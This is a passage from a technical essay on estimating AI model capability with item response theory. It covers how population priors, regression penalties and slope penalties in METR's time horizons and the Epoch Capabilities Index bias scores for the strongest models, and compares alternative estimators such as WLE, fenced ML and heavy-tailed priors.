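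With 200 questions, the same prior would lower the predicted accuracy by only 1.6 points. Adding random errors like those for similar targets would give an average absolute error of about 1.9 points, but Zhang and colleagues found 3.0. As with ATLAS, more evidence reduced the error less than it would have if the prior were the main cause. The item parameters may matter more here, because results from the weakest half of the models give little information about which hard questions a strong model can solve.

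### Why ridge regression is related evidence

The ridge regression in the study by Zhang and colleagues predicts a model's accuracy on the full set of questions from its answers to the sampled ones. It gives each question a weight, and a squared penalty keeps the weights small. If every weight were zero, the prediction for any new model would be the average accuracy of the source models. The penalty therefore pulls predictions toward that average, much as a population prior pulls an ability estimate toward the calibration mean.

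Some of this pull toward the source models' average would remain without a penalty. If the score on the sample is the only predictor, the best-fitting slope is the reliability of that score among the source models, so ordinary regression reproduces Kelley's formula. Suppose the source models' true accuracies have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 7 points, and chance error in a 50-question score also has a standard deviation of 7 points. The slope is then 0.5, and the prediction for a new model with a true accuracy of 80% is 65% on average. The same slope gives the most accurate prediction available from the score for a model like the sources. EAP also trades bias for much stronger models for accuracy on models like the sources.

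The penalty in ridge regression acts like a prior on the weights of the questions, whereas MAP and EAP place a prior on the new model's ability. These priors have different effects as the test gets longer. In the simple example, a sample of 200 questions raises the slope to 0.8 and the prediction to 74%, which reduces the shortfall from 15 points to 6. The actual error of ridge regression fell only from 13.6 to 11.1.

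One reason is that the regression learns its weights entirely from weak models. If every source model fails a question, its answers do not vary and it gets zero weight, so a strong model gets no credit for solving it. Adding more such questions doesn't help. A response model, however, treats a correct answer to a hard question as evidence of high ability, even if few calibration models answered it correctly. Ridge regression's large errors are therefore a poor guide to how large the bias is in an adaptive test.

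Zhang and colleagues adapted the corrected sample average from a statistical method called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It uses data from past models without pulling the new model's estimate toward theirs. For each new model, it fits a regression that predicts success on a question from how the past models did on that question. It then adjusts the sample average for the difference in predicted difficulty between the sampled and unsampled questions. If the predictions are poor, they add little to the average. This method beat the plain average for stronger models on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, although its advantage shrank from 12.6% with 50 questions to 2.3% with 200.

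For stronger models, the plain average of 100 random questions had an error of 3.1 points, lower than any method achieved with 50 questions. When the targets resembled the sources, the plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points, higher than the 2.7 points of the best method with 50. These averages do not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that doubling the sample also beats every other method in this case.

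Nearly all the methods except the plain average also had larger errors for new models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were less similar to those of the source models. Similarity was measured after allowing for the agreement that the models' accuracies alone would produce. A new model can therefore be outside the range of old data in ways other than high ability, and correcting the prior mean would not address them.

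### An experiment to isolate the prior

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues changed only the prior, so their results cannot show how much of the error it causes. A suitable experiment could use existing leaderboard data, because it needs only each model's answer to every question. It would combine the weak-to-strong split of Zhang and colleagues with an adaptive test:

1. Calibrate the items on the weakest half of the models, and give each of the strongest 30% a 30-item adaptive test. Save the items and the answers.
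2. Score each saved test several times with the same item parameters, changing only the prior. The priors would include a standard normal one, one with a standard deviation of 5 and a flat one, all with the same wide limits on θ.
3. Calibrate the items again on all the models, place the new parameters on the original scale using the weak half, and rescore the same answers with each prior.
4. Repeat the adaptive tests from the beginning with each prior, since the prior also influences which items the examinee sees and when the test stops.

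The second step measures the direct effect of the prior, because only the prior differs between the scores. The researchers should report the signed differences. If the average target is 3.2 standard deviations above the calibration mean and the answers supply 7.5 units of information, the standard normal prior should lower the estimate by 0.38 and the wide prior by 0.02, an expected difference of about 0.36. Because each comparison uses identical answers, this difference would vary between targets by a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so 30 strong models would be enough to estimate the average difference to within about 0.02.

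The third step shows how much the scores change when the item parameters are re-estimated with data from strong models. If, say, the wide prior raises the scores by 0.36 and the new parameters raise them by another 0.5, widening the prior corrects less than half of the understatement. The new parameters could also lower the scores, for instance if chance errors had made some items look harder than they are.

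The experiment also needs a reference score, because a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. The best available reference is the score on the whole bank with the new parameters and no population prior. The researchers could compare each prior's average signed error and mean squared error against this reference. They should also run the procedure on a few models held out from the weak half, for which the effect of changing the prior should average about zero.

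To help interpret the results, the researchers could simulate answers from the response model at each strong model's estimated ability and put them through the same steps. If changing the prior shifts the real scores by more or less than the simulated ones, the response model probably does not describe the strong models well.

### The distance to current models

The results so far come from fairly modest extrapolations. In their test of later models, Li and colleagues calibrated on models released before May 2024, so a model released in October 2026 is about two and a half years newer than the newest of them. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the strongest models in their full population had abilities (θ) of about 2.5. Converting the years since May 2024 into units of θ would require models that have taken both the old items and much harder ones.

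The old items alone are not enough, because models with abilities far above the hardest item's difficulty would get almost the same estimate, as in the earlier example of abilities 4 and 6.

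## Penalties in published capability scales for frontier models

Two scales that researchers use to track the strongest AI models, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have less trouble with outdated items because their makers keep adding harder ones. METR measures how well AI models work autonomously, and Epoch AI tracks trends in AI. Both organisations have fitted their scales with squared penalties, as in ridge regression. How such a penalty affects the newest model's estimate depends on which parameter it shrinks.

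### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks on which it should succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and each model typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits this curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task length, h is the model's horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the two-parameter response model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. However, METR takes the difficulties from human working times, not from earlier AI models' answers, and gives each examinee its own slope rather than each item its own discrimination.

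METR also fits each model separately, whereas *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits them jointly in a Bayesian model with a time trend. In METR's fits, older models' results therefore don't affect a new model's horizon, and there is no calibration mean for a prior to pull it toward.

The fit did contain a penalty until 3 March 2026, but on the slope. METR chose h and β to maximise

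C × log-likelihood − β²

with C = 10. The log-likelihood gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that many similar tasks do not dominate the result. METR describes the penalty as a mistake and has raised C to 100,000, which leaves it with no practical effect. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Before it, the penalty had overstated the horizons of some strong models by as much as a quarter.

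### How a flatter curve lengthens the horizon

The penalty pulls β toward zero, which flattens the curve. It doesn't involve h, so at the best fit the weighted average of the predicted success rates still equals the observed average. The curve can therefore tilt but can't move down as a whole. Suppose that this holds the log-odds of success near a constant c at the mean log task length m. Then β(log h − m) = c, and so

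log h = m + c/β

A smaller β raises the horizon of a model that succeeds on most tasks, because its c is positive, and lowers the horizon of a model that fails on most tasks, because its c is negative. With c = 2, moving β from 0.80 to 0.76 raises c/β from 2.50 to 2.63 and h by about 14%. With c = −2, the same change lowers h by about 12%. These numbers are illustrative and not METR's, but METR also found that the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The penalty therefore exaggerated the progress from old models to new ones, whereas a common prior on ability would have understated it.

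The formula is approximate because the fit preserves the average success rate rather than the log-odds at one task length. If tasks cover a wide range on both sides of the horizon, changing the curve's slope hardly moves the point where it crosses 50%. Suppose the tasks are spread evenly in log length from one second to 30 hours. Lowering β from 0.80 to 0.76 then raises a horizon of 1.5 hours by about 2%, but one of 30 hours by about 10%. The METR suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the strongest models' curves at long task lengths.

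METR also reports 80% horizons, which it calculates from the same two parameters using the formula h × (1/4)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is 18% of the 50% horizon at β = 0.80 and 16% at β = 0.76. The penalty generally lowered the 80% horizons, even though it raised many of the 50% horizons.

Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on its scale in March 2026, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This change could only improve the model's record, but it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 while almost doubling the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. In Rulison and Loken's adaptive tests, mistakes on easy items lowered able students' ability estimates because the item discriminations were fixed, whereas METR's fit also estimates the slope.

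### One slope for every model

METR considered pulling the slopes toward their average instead of toward zero. Predictions for held-out tasks kept improving as this pull got stronger, and at its limit all models share a single slope. To compare this version with the alternatives, METR left out one task family at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The shared slope predicted best by both squared error and likelihood. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more error through noise than it removes.

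Pooling slopes uses other models' results to interpret a new model's answers, but it doesn't pull the new model's ability estimate toward theirs. If a model's own slope equals the shared one, pooling leaves its horizon unchanged, however far ahead of the others it is, whereas a population prior would still lower it. Pooling lowers a strong model's horizon if its own slope is flatter than the shared one and raises it if the slope is steeper.

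For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a horizon of a little over 8 hours instead of 12. This reduction is larger than the one from removing the penalty. It may well be an improvement, but the held-out test can't show this for a model this strong, because the test error is averaged over all models and task families, and no task in the suite shows how success falls off beyond 30 hours. METR has also not yet tried giving each task its own discrimination, as an ordinary response model would.

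### The other uncertainties in the horizons

METR considers the task distribution the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice in the analysis. The table follows the order of METR's overview.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Not given separately |
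| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly lower |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0% to 50% |
| More complex response models | Unclear | Unclear |

An earlier revision of the suite shows how much the tasks matter. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. Random variation between runs and a new software framework also contributed to the changes, but METR attributes only a small share to the software. Both sets of estimates included the slope penalty, so the penalty alone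 can't explain these shifts.

The confidence intervals are also much wider than the correction for the penalty. Under the old suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original time horizon paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because different models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

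On METR's scale, errors in task length correspond to errors in item difficulty. They probably favour the strongest models, because METR tends to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its analysis puts 80% of such estimates within a factor of four of the true length.

To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to data without noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a shared slope the reduction was only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two methods nearly agreed after the adjustment. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and a simpler check that capped all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%. Most of the alternatives METR tried lower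 the 50% horizons of frontier models, whereas a score that a population prior had pulled down would need to be raised.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they have taken different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, which treats a whole benchmark as a single item:

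expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. The paper fits all three kinds of parameter together by least squares, with a squared penalty of strength 0.1, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It does not specify which parameters are penalized, and the direction of the penalty's effect depends on this. A penalty on capability would pull a strong model's estimate toward zero. A penalty on the slopes would flatten the benchmark curves, so a score above 50% would imply a capability further above the benchmark's difficulty.

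If the penalty did act on capability, its effect was probably small for models with well-matched benchmarks. Suppose a model has seven scores, about the average number per model, all near 50%, and the difficulties stay fixed. Epoch AI has published slopes for two benchmarks that correspond to roughly 2 and 5.5 in the paper's units. In the linear approximation, a penalty of 0.1C² would then remove about 5% of the capability estimate with the flatter slope and 1% with the steeper one. If all seven scores were near 90% instead, it would remove about 31% and 6%, because a score near the ceiling changes little with capability. Ho and colleagues tested different benchmarks, anchors and curve shapes, but not different penalties.

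The index's scaling would have cancelled part of any such pull. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If a penalty shrank every model's raw capability by the same fraction, this rescaling would undo it. Only the effect of a stronger pull on the newest model would remain. For example, if the two anchor models have raw capabilities of 1.9 and 2.65, a newer model at 3.2 scores 164.7. Reducing all three by 5% leaves that score unchanged, but if the newer model loses 10% while the anchors lose 5%, its score falls to 160.2.

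Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which has replaced the penalised fit in the current index. It uses flat priors on capability and difficulty, both between −50 and 50 in the units of the fit, and the reported score is the posterior mean. A flat prior does not pull a strong model toward older ones unless the model's estimate comes near the upper limit. If the typical slope lies between the two published values, that limit is at least 240 index points above the average benchmark difficulty, far beyond any current model.

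With a flat prior, the posterior mean can even overestimate a model's ability. If nearly all of the model's scores are close to 100%, the posterior has a long upper tail, which raises the mean. Epoch AI limits this problem by including only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

The current fit does shrink the benchmarks' slopes toward a typical value. Each slope has a prior whose spread is estimated from all the benchmarks, and the shrinkage is stronger for benchmarks with few useful scores. As with METR's curve, the effect on a model's capability estimate depends on its score. Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 0.08 per index point and the fit raises it to 0.10. A score of 80% then implies a capability 13.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 17.3, which is 3.5 points too low. A score of 20% gives an estimate 3.5 points too high. A frontier model often scores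 above 50% on older benchmarks and below 50% on the newest ones, so slope errors don't consistently raise or lower its estimate.

### What refitting all models together does for the newest one

Epoch AI refits every model and benchmark together as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. METR's time horizons are one of the benchmarks, so errors in METR's curve-fitting can also affect the index.

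A joint fit removes one weakness of the adaptive tests because it includes the newest model in the calibration population. That model's results help determine how hard the benchmarks are and can correct difficulty estimates that weaker models had left uncertain. But one strong model is not enough to calibrate a very hard benchmark. If every other model scores near zero, a score of 40% for the newest model mainly shows how hard the benchmark is for that model, and adds little evidence of how far ahead of the others the model is. That evidence has to come from benchmarks where older models also have useful scores, and the newest model may be close to the ceiling on those.

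Ho and colleagues thought their fit had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models scored so low on them. If so, a good score on such a benchmark would imply too high a capability. This is the reverse of the problem in Fluid Benchmarking, where priors on the item parameters may make unsolved items look too easy. Once more strong models have taken a new benchmark, a refit can correct its estimated difficulty and change the earlier scores too.

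Refitting would not remove every error. Ho and colleagues note that mistakes in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%, but the index's curve still approaches 100% as capability rises. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, that score implies a capability only 14 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however strong the model really is. The joint fit can absorb part of this error by flattening the slope, but the rest lowers the capability estimates of the strongest models.

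The anchors add uncertainty for models above GPT-5. The scale sets the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points, so any error in estimating that gap rescales every other distance. If the fit makes the gap 5% too large, a true lead of 15 points over GPT-5 appears as 14.3. In one edition of Epoch AI's index, the 90% intervals run from 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and from 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini interval is 4.7 points wide, which is about four months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds for the frontier since September 2024.

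## Wider priors and estimators without a population prior

METR removed the effect of its penalty by changing one constant and refitting the curves. Someone running an adaptive test can similarly rescore the saved answers with a weaker prior, or with none. This raises a strong examinee's score but adds random error to everyone's scores, and it can't make up for a lack of hard items.

### Widening the normal prior

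A normal prior pulls an estimate at distance d from the prior mean with a force of d/τ², so doubling τ divides the pull at that distance by four. The table shows the effect in the 30-item example with b = 2, for examinees who get their expected scores.

| Prior standard deviation | Estimate for true ability 3 | Estimate for true ability 4 | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 3.23 | 0.63 |
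| 2 | 2.88 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2.98 | 3.95 | 0.97 |

The first doubling of the prior standard deviation makes estimates for ordinary examinees only slightly less accurate. In the normal approximation with 7.5 units of information, it raises the mean squared error over a standard normal population from 0.118 to 0.126, compared with 0.133 for ML. The wider prior keeps about half of the original prior's advantage over ML. At θ = 4, it lowers the mean squared error from 0.33 to 0.14. With the wider prior, a test that stops at a posterior standard deviation of 0.3 needs 44 well-matched items instead of 41.

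A very wide prior causes more trouble during the test. After one correct answer to an item with b = 0, the MAP estimate is 0.40 if the prior standard deviation is 1, 1.04 if it is 2, and 2.29 if it is 5. Half of average examinees answer that first item correctly, and with the widest prior the program would then give them an item they have only a 9% chance of solving.

*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) favours prior standard deviations of 4 and above, but for a narrower purpose. It uses a simulation and data from an American school test to compare ways of scoring pupils who answer everything correctly or everything incorrectly, for whom ML gives no finite estimate. A good method had to place a pupil with a perfect score above the difficulty of every item that pupil saw, and above the ML estimate for a pupil with one mistake. MAP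 met these conditions when the prior standard deviation was at least 4. Assigning a constant and several variants of ML also worked.

In the 30-item example, if the tester uses MAP only for perfect scores, a narrow prior can rank a perfect examinee below one who made a mistake. The ML estimate for 29 correct answers is 5.37, while the MAP estimate for 30 correct answers is 3.90, 5.11 or 6.32 for prior standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4, respectively. Only the widest of these priors ranks the perfect examinee higher. This is a reason to use a wide prior for extreme scores, but it doesn't show that a standard deviation of 4 is the most accurate choice for a strong examinee who gets some items wrong.

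### Maximum likelihood and Warm's correction

With a flat prior, the MAP estimate equals the ML estimate, as Engicht and colleagues note. ML does not pull estimates toward the calibration mean, but it has a smaller bias away from the difficulty of the items. In the 30-item example, an examinee at θ = 4 gets about 26.4 items right on average. A score of 29 gives an estimate of 5.37, which is 1.37 too high, while a score of 24 gives 3.39, which is only 0.61 too low. The two scores are about equally far from the average, but their errors don't cancel because each additional correct answer near the top of the score range raises the estimate more than the one before.

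Lord (1981), in *Unbiased Estimators of Ability Parameters, and of Their Parallel-Forms Reliability*, determined the size of this bias, and published the journal version in 1983. For items that all have a = 1, it is

bias of ML ≈ −J/(2I²), with J = Σ P(1 − P)(1 − 2P)

The sum runs over all items, and I is the information. On items that are easy for the examinee, P is above one half, so J is negative and the bias is positive. In the example, I is 3.15 and J is −2.40 at θ = 4, which makes the ML estimate about 0.12 too high on average.

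Warm's weighted likelihood estimator (WLE) adds J/(2I) to the slope of the log-likelihood and takes the ability at which the total is zero. Near the peak, the slope changes by I for each unit of ability, so the added term moves the estimate by J/(2I²), which cancels the leading part of the bias. For items with a = 1, the added term is at most one half in magnitude, while a standard normal prior changes the slope by 4 at θ = 4. The WLE term pulls the estimate toward the difficulty of the items the examinee took rather than the mean of the calibration population, and it is zero when the items' difficulty matches the examinee's ability.

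When all the items are identical, WLE amounts to adding half a correct answer and half a wrong one to the examinee's record, so a perfect score gets a finite estimate, 6.11 in the example. The WLE estimate for an examinee at θ = 4 is 4.00 when averaged over all the scores that examinee might get.

Linacre (2009), in *The Efficacy of Warm's Weighted Mean Likelihood Estimate (WLE) Correction*, checked Warm's correction by exact calculation instead of simulation. His test had 25 items spaced 0.2 apart and centred on zero, and he weighted the estimate for every possible pattern of answers by its probability. The correction removed the bias of ML between −4 and 4. The correction was largest, 0.23, at an ability of 3.6, which is 1.2 above the hardest item. Within 2 units of the centre, the bias of ML was below 0.1, which Linacre considers negligible for practical purposes. The correction also worked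 in shorter tests with at least seven items.

Simulated adaptive tests also provide evidence for using WLE over ML, but weaker evidence against Bayesian scoring. In *Precision of Warm's Weighted Likelihood Estimates for a Polytomous Model*, Wang and Wang used items that award partial credit. WLE was more accurate than ML in fixed-length tests. WLE and ML had less bias than EAP and MAP but larger standard errors, and the Bayesian tests were more efficient. The differences in mean between the four methods were not statistically significant.

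*Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2026) compared the same four estimators across 4,000 simulated item banks with a guessing floor. WLE was the most robust overall. It avoided the shrinkage of EAP and MAP and handled extreme abilities better than ML, which had trouble with them even in banks of 500 items. For large banks, the article recommends WLE with a fixed length, such as 35 items, or a strict precision rule.

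WLE protects little against luck at the start of a test. In the three-answer example that introduced the estimators, it gives 2.50, almost the same as ML's 2.56 and far above MAP's 0.81. WLE also assumes that the item parameters are correct. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* points out that WLE is no longer unbiased when the parameters are estimates, and tests a corrected version that treats them as quantities measured with error. For a strong AI model, whose hardest items have few correct answers in the calibration data, calibration error may be larger than the small bias that WLE removes.

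### Bounds and fences

Testers who use ML often set upper and lower limits on the estimate. The choice of limit can matter even if few examinees reach it. In the 30-item example, an examinee at θ = 4 gets a perfect score on only 2% of tests, but raising the upper limit from 6 to 10 increases the root mean squared error from 0.67 to 1.07.

Han (2016) proposed a smoother alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method With Fences for Short-Length Tests*. The method adds two imaginary items, called fences, to every examinee's answers: an extremely easy one always scored as correct and an extremely hard one always scored as wrong. Both have a high discrimination, for example 3. At that value, the upper fence pulls the estimate down with a force equal to 3 times the probability of answering it correctly. The force is 1.5 at the fence and never more than 3, but it is close to zero well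 below the fence, so the fences have little effect over most of the scale.

The position of the upper fence greatly affects a strong examinee's estimate. In the 30-item example, examinees at θ = 4 and θ = 6 who get their expected scores receive estimates of 3.56 and 4.14 with a fence at 3.5. With a fence at 8, they receive 4.00 and 5.99. A perfect score then gets 7.09, but this estimate depends heavily on where the tester put the fence.

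*Analyzing the Maximum Likelihood Score Estimation Method with Fences in ca-MST* (Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk, 2019) compares maximum likelihood estimation with fences to ML and EAP in simulated tests that adapt in blocks. The simulations used 159 real items from an international eighth-grade mathematics test and 5,000 simulated examinees, with abilities drawn either from a standard normal distribution or evenly from −3 to 3. The table gives the root mean squared errors for the three-stage tests.

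| Abilities | Total items | ML | EAP | ML with fences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 | 3.08 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Normal | 60 | 1.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Even | 15 | 4.25 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Even | 60 | 2.52 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

When abilities were spread evenly, fences were almost as accurate as EAP and had less bias at the extremes. ML's huge errors probably come from perfect and near-perfect scores, since the items had an average difficulty of 0.51 and a standard deviation of only 0.53. The article is inconsistent about whether ML or EAP has more bias at extreme abilities, so its comparison of those two is less useful.

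Şahin and Boztunç Öztürk give ±3.5 as example positions for the fences. If they used those positions, all the evenly spread abilities were between the fences, and the good results do not apply to an examinee above the upper one. They also say the upper fence must be harder than every real item, so a tester who adds harder items for stronger AI models may have to move it.

### Changing the shape of the prior

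A prior can also be nearly flat over most of the scale and fall steeply only near its ends. Wang, Hanson and Lau used a beta distribution, which covers a limited interval and can take this shape, and called the resulting estimator essentially unbiased MAP, or EU-MAP. If the interval runs from −6 to 6 and both shape parameters are 1.5, the density at θ = 4 is 75% of its peak, and the prior pulls with a force of 0.2, compared with 4 for the standard normal prior. In the 30-item example, the estimate at the expected score is 3.94.

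They compared EU-MAP with ordinary MAP, WLE, ML and a similar version of EAP, varying the item bank and the shape of the prior. EU-MAP performed best overall despite its slightly higher root mean squared error, and it did reasonably well when tests stopped at a fixed posterior variance. Practical constraints on the test had little effect on its bias.

A prior limited to an interval is risky for an examinee whose ability lies above it. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) notes that ML, WLE, MAP and EAP converge as a test gets longer, but for MAP and EAP this requires a prior that is continuous and positive at the true ability. A normal prior meets that condition at every ability, even if it is badly placed. A prior that ends at 5 fails it for an examinee at θ = 6 and caps the estimate, as a grid that ends too low does.

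*Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* (2020) defends a truncated normal prior for a work disability questionnaire. The justification is that only about one person in 16,000 should be more than four standard deviations from the mean, and no one among 1.7 million respondents would be expected to be beyond five. That reasoning does not apply to an AI model built to outperform earlier models.

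Heavy-tailed priors reduce the pull without imposing a limit. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom looks like a normal curve in the middle but has much thicker tails. It puts 1.4% of examinees above 4, whereas the standard normal puts 0.003% there. Its pull is

4θ/(3 + θ²)

At θ = 1 the t prior's pull is 1, the same as the standard normal prior's. At θ = 4 it is 0.84, compared with 4 for the normal prior, and at θ = 6 it falls to 0.62 while the normal prior's rises to 6. The t distribution's larger standard deviation accounts for little of the difference, since narrowing the distribution until its standard deviation is 1 raises the pull at θ = 4 only to 0.94.

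In the 30-item example, this prior gives estimates of 2.83 and 3.75 for true abilities of 3 and 4, so a true gain of 1 appears as 0.91. At a true ability of 6, the estimate is 5.15, compared with 3.78 under the standard normal prior.

*Posterior expectations for large observations* (Dawid, 1973) gave conditions under which a prior loses its influence when the data are far from it, and *On outlier rejection phenomena in Bayes inference* (O'Hagan, 1979) developed the idea further. When two sources of information conflict, the one with the heavier tails tends to lose influence. With a normal prior and normal errors, both keep their influence, so the estimate is always a compromise between them.

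A perfect score does not fit this theory well, because its likelihood never falls as θ rises. Only the prior can then keep the estimate finite, and a prior with a very heavy tail may not. Under a t prior with 1 degree of freedom, the EAP estimate for a perfect score is infinite.

### The case for keeping some prior

For a strong examinee, an estimator with more bias can be more accurate than one with less. The next table compares the methods for an examinee at θ = 4 who takes the 30 items with b = 2. Its values are averages over all possible scores, so the estimates differ slightly from those at the expected score.

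| Method | Average estimate | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| MAP, normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 3.24 | 0.81 |
| MAP, normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 3.80 | 0.50 |
| MAP, t prior, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.85 | 0.59 |
| WLE | 4.00 | 0.59 |
| ML with an upper limit of 6 | 4.14 | 0.67 |
| ML with an upper limit of 10 | 4.23 | 1.07 |

The moderately wide normal prior has the smallest error, because it reduces the error from very lucky scores by more than it adds in bias. It loses this advantage with stronger examinees, and at θ = 6 its error is 1.21, compared with 0.78 for WLE. A tester who wants one reliable score for a single AI model may reasonably accept a small bias, but a tester who tracks progress over several generations has more reason to choose WLE, since bias, unlike random error, accumulates in the trend.

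A wider prior also corrects less for luck. If an examinee from a standard normal population gets an ML estimate of 3 from a test with 7.5 units of information, the correct standard normal prior lowers the estimate to 2.65. A prior with a standard deviation of 2 lowers it only to 2.90, which leaves in most of the error expected from luck.

Even the standard normal prior offers limited protection against lucky scores when AI models are close together in ability. If 100 equally able models take this test, the luckiest one has an ML estimate about 0.92 above the true value, on average. The prior shrinks differences by 12%, which reduces this lead only to 0.81. Retesting the top few models with new items would be a better safeguard, and it would not lower the score of a truly exceptional model.

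### One estimator for choosing items and another for the score

The case for a prior is strongest early in the test, when the program needs a stable estimate to choose the next item. *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules* (Sorrel, Barrada and colleagues, 2020) found that EAP was generally better than ML in the first stages and that the two converged after a medium to large number of items. A tester can therefore use EAP to choose the items and a different estimator for the final score. According to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, operational tests often start with EAP and use ML at the end.

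The combination works because the likelihood depends only on the items and the answers, not on how the program chose the items. Rescoring with ML or WLE therefore removes the prior's direct pull. ATLAS could rescore its adaptive tests this way, since Li and colleagues already use WLE for the complete bank.

The precision of the final score still depends on the items that the prior helped to choose. In the earlier adaptive example, ten correct answers in a row supplied only 0.70 units of information at θ = 4. If the next 20 items are each 0.8 below the examinee's ability, the total information after 30 items is about 5.0 instead of 7.5, and the ML standard error is 0.45 instead of 0.37.

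Better rules for choosing items might recover some of this loss, but probably not much. *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages* (2000) compared choosing the most informative item at the current estimate with four rules that consider a range of abilities. Two of the four also use the posterior. The four rules did marginally better early in the test for examinees at −3 and −2, but they appeared to add no precision in tests of more than 10 items. A higher starting point or a wider prior for the first few items would address the cause more directly.

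The stopping rule has to change along with the final estimator. When the posterior standard deviation reaches 0.3, the standard error of ML is 0.31 if the prior is standard normal and 0.38 if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5. *Interactions Between Termination Criteria and Ability Estimators in Computerized Adaptive Testing* also found that EAP tended to stop too early under a precision rule. A tester who plans to report WLE should base the rule on the information at that estimate, without counting the prior.

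### What the bank does not supply

All these methods use the same answers. The last table again uses the 30 items with b = 2 and averages each estimate over all possible scores.

| True ability | Chance of a perfect score | MAP, standard deviation 1 | MAP, standard deviation 2 | WLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 3.24 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 58% | 3.79 | 4.84 | 5.57 |
| 8 | 93% | 3.89 | 5.07 | 6.03 |

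WLE recovers most of the difference between θ = 4 and θ = 6 but less than a quarter of the difference between θ = 6 and θ = 8. No WLE score on this test can exceed 6.11, so an examinee at θ = 20 would get about the same score as one at θ = 8.

*Item-Weighted Likelihood Method for Measuring Growth in Longitudinal Study* weights each item by its share of the test's information at a given ability. In its simulations, this weighting produced less bias and error than ML, MAP and WLE at high and low abilities. But the article acknowledges that a very high score shows that an examinee is strong, but not precisely how strong, and that the true ability may be well beyond the test's range.

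Adding harder items helps far more than changing the estimator. At θ = 6, the 30 items with b = 2 provide 0.53 units of information, while ten items with b = 6 would provide 2.5. Until such items exist, a tester can report a lower limit instead of a point estimate. An examinee below θ = 4.25 would answer all 30 items correctly in fewer than 5% of tests, so a perfect score is good evidence that ability is above 4.25 but gives almost no information about how far above.

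## Priors estimated from recent examinees or from background facts

The remedies in the last section weaken the prior. A tester can instead keep the prior's strength and move its centre to match the people or AI models now taking the test. The new centre can be estimated from recent examinees' answers or from facts about the new examinee, such as an earlier test score or, for an AI model, its release date or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it).

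### Learning the prior from recent examinees

Statisticians call a prior whose mean or spread comes from data on examinees an empirical-Bayes prior. To build one for a strong new generation, a tester takes four steps:

1. Collect the answers of recent examinees who resemble the newcomer, leaving out the newcomer's own.
2. Keep the item parameters at their calibrated values, so that the scale does not move.
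3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation τ of ability that make the collected answers most probable.
4. Score the newcomer by MAP or EAP, using a normal prior with that mean and standard deviation.

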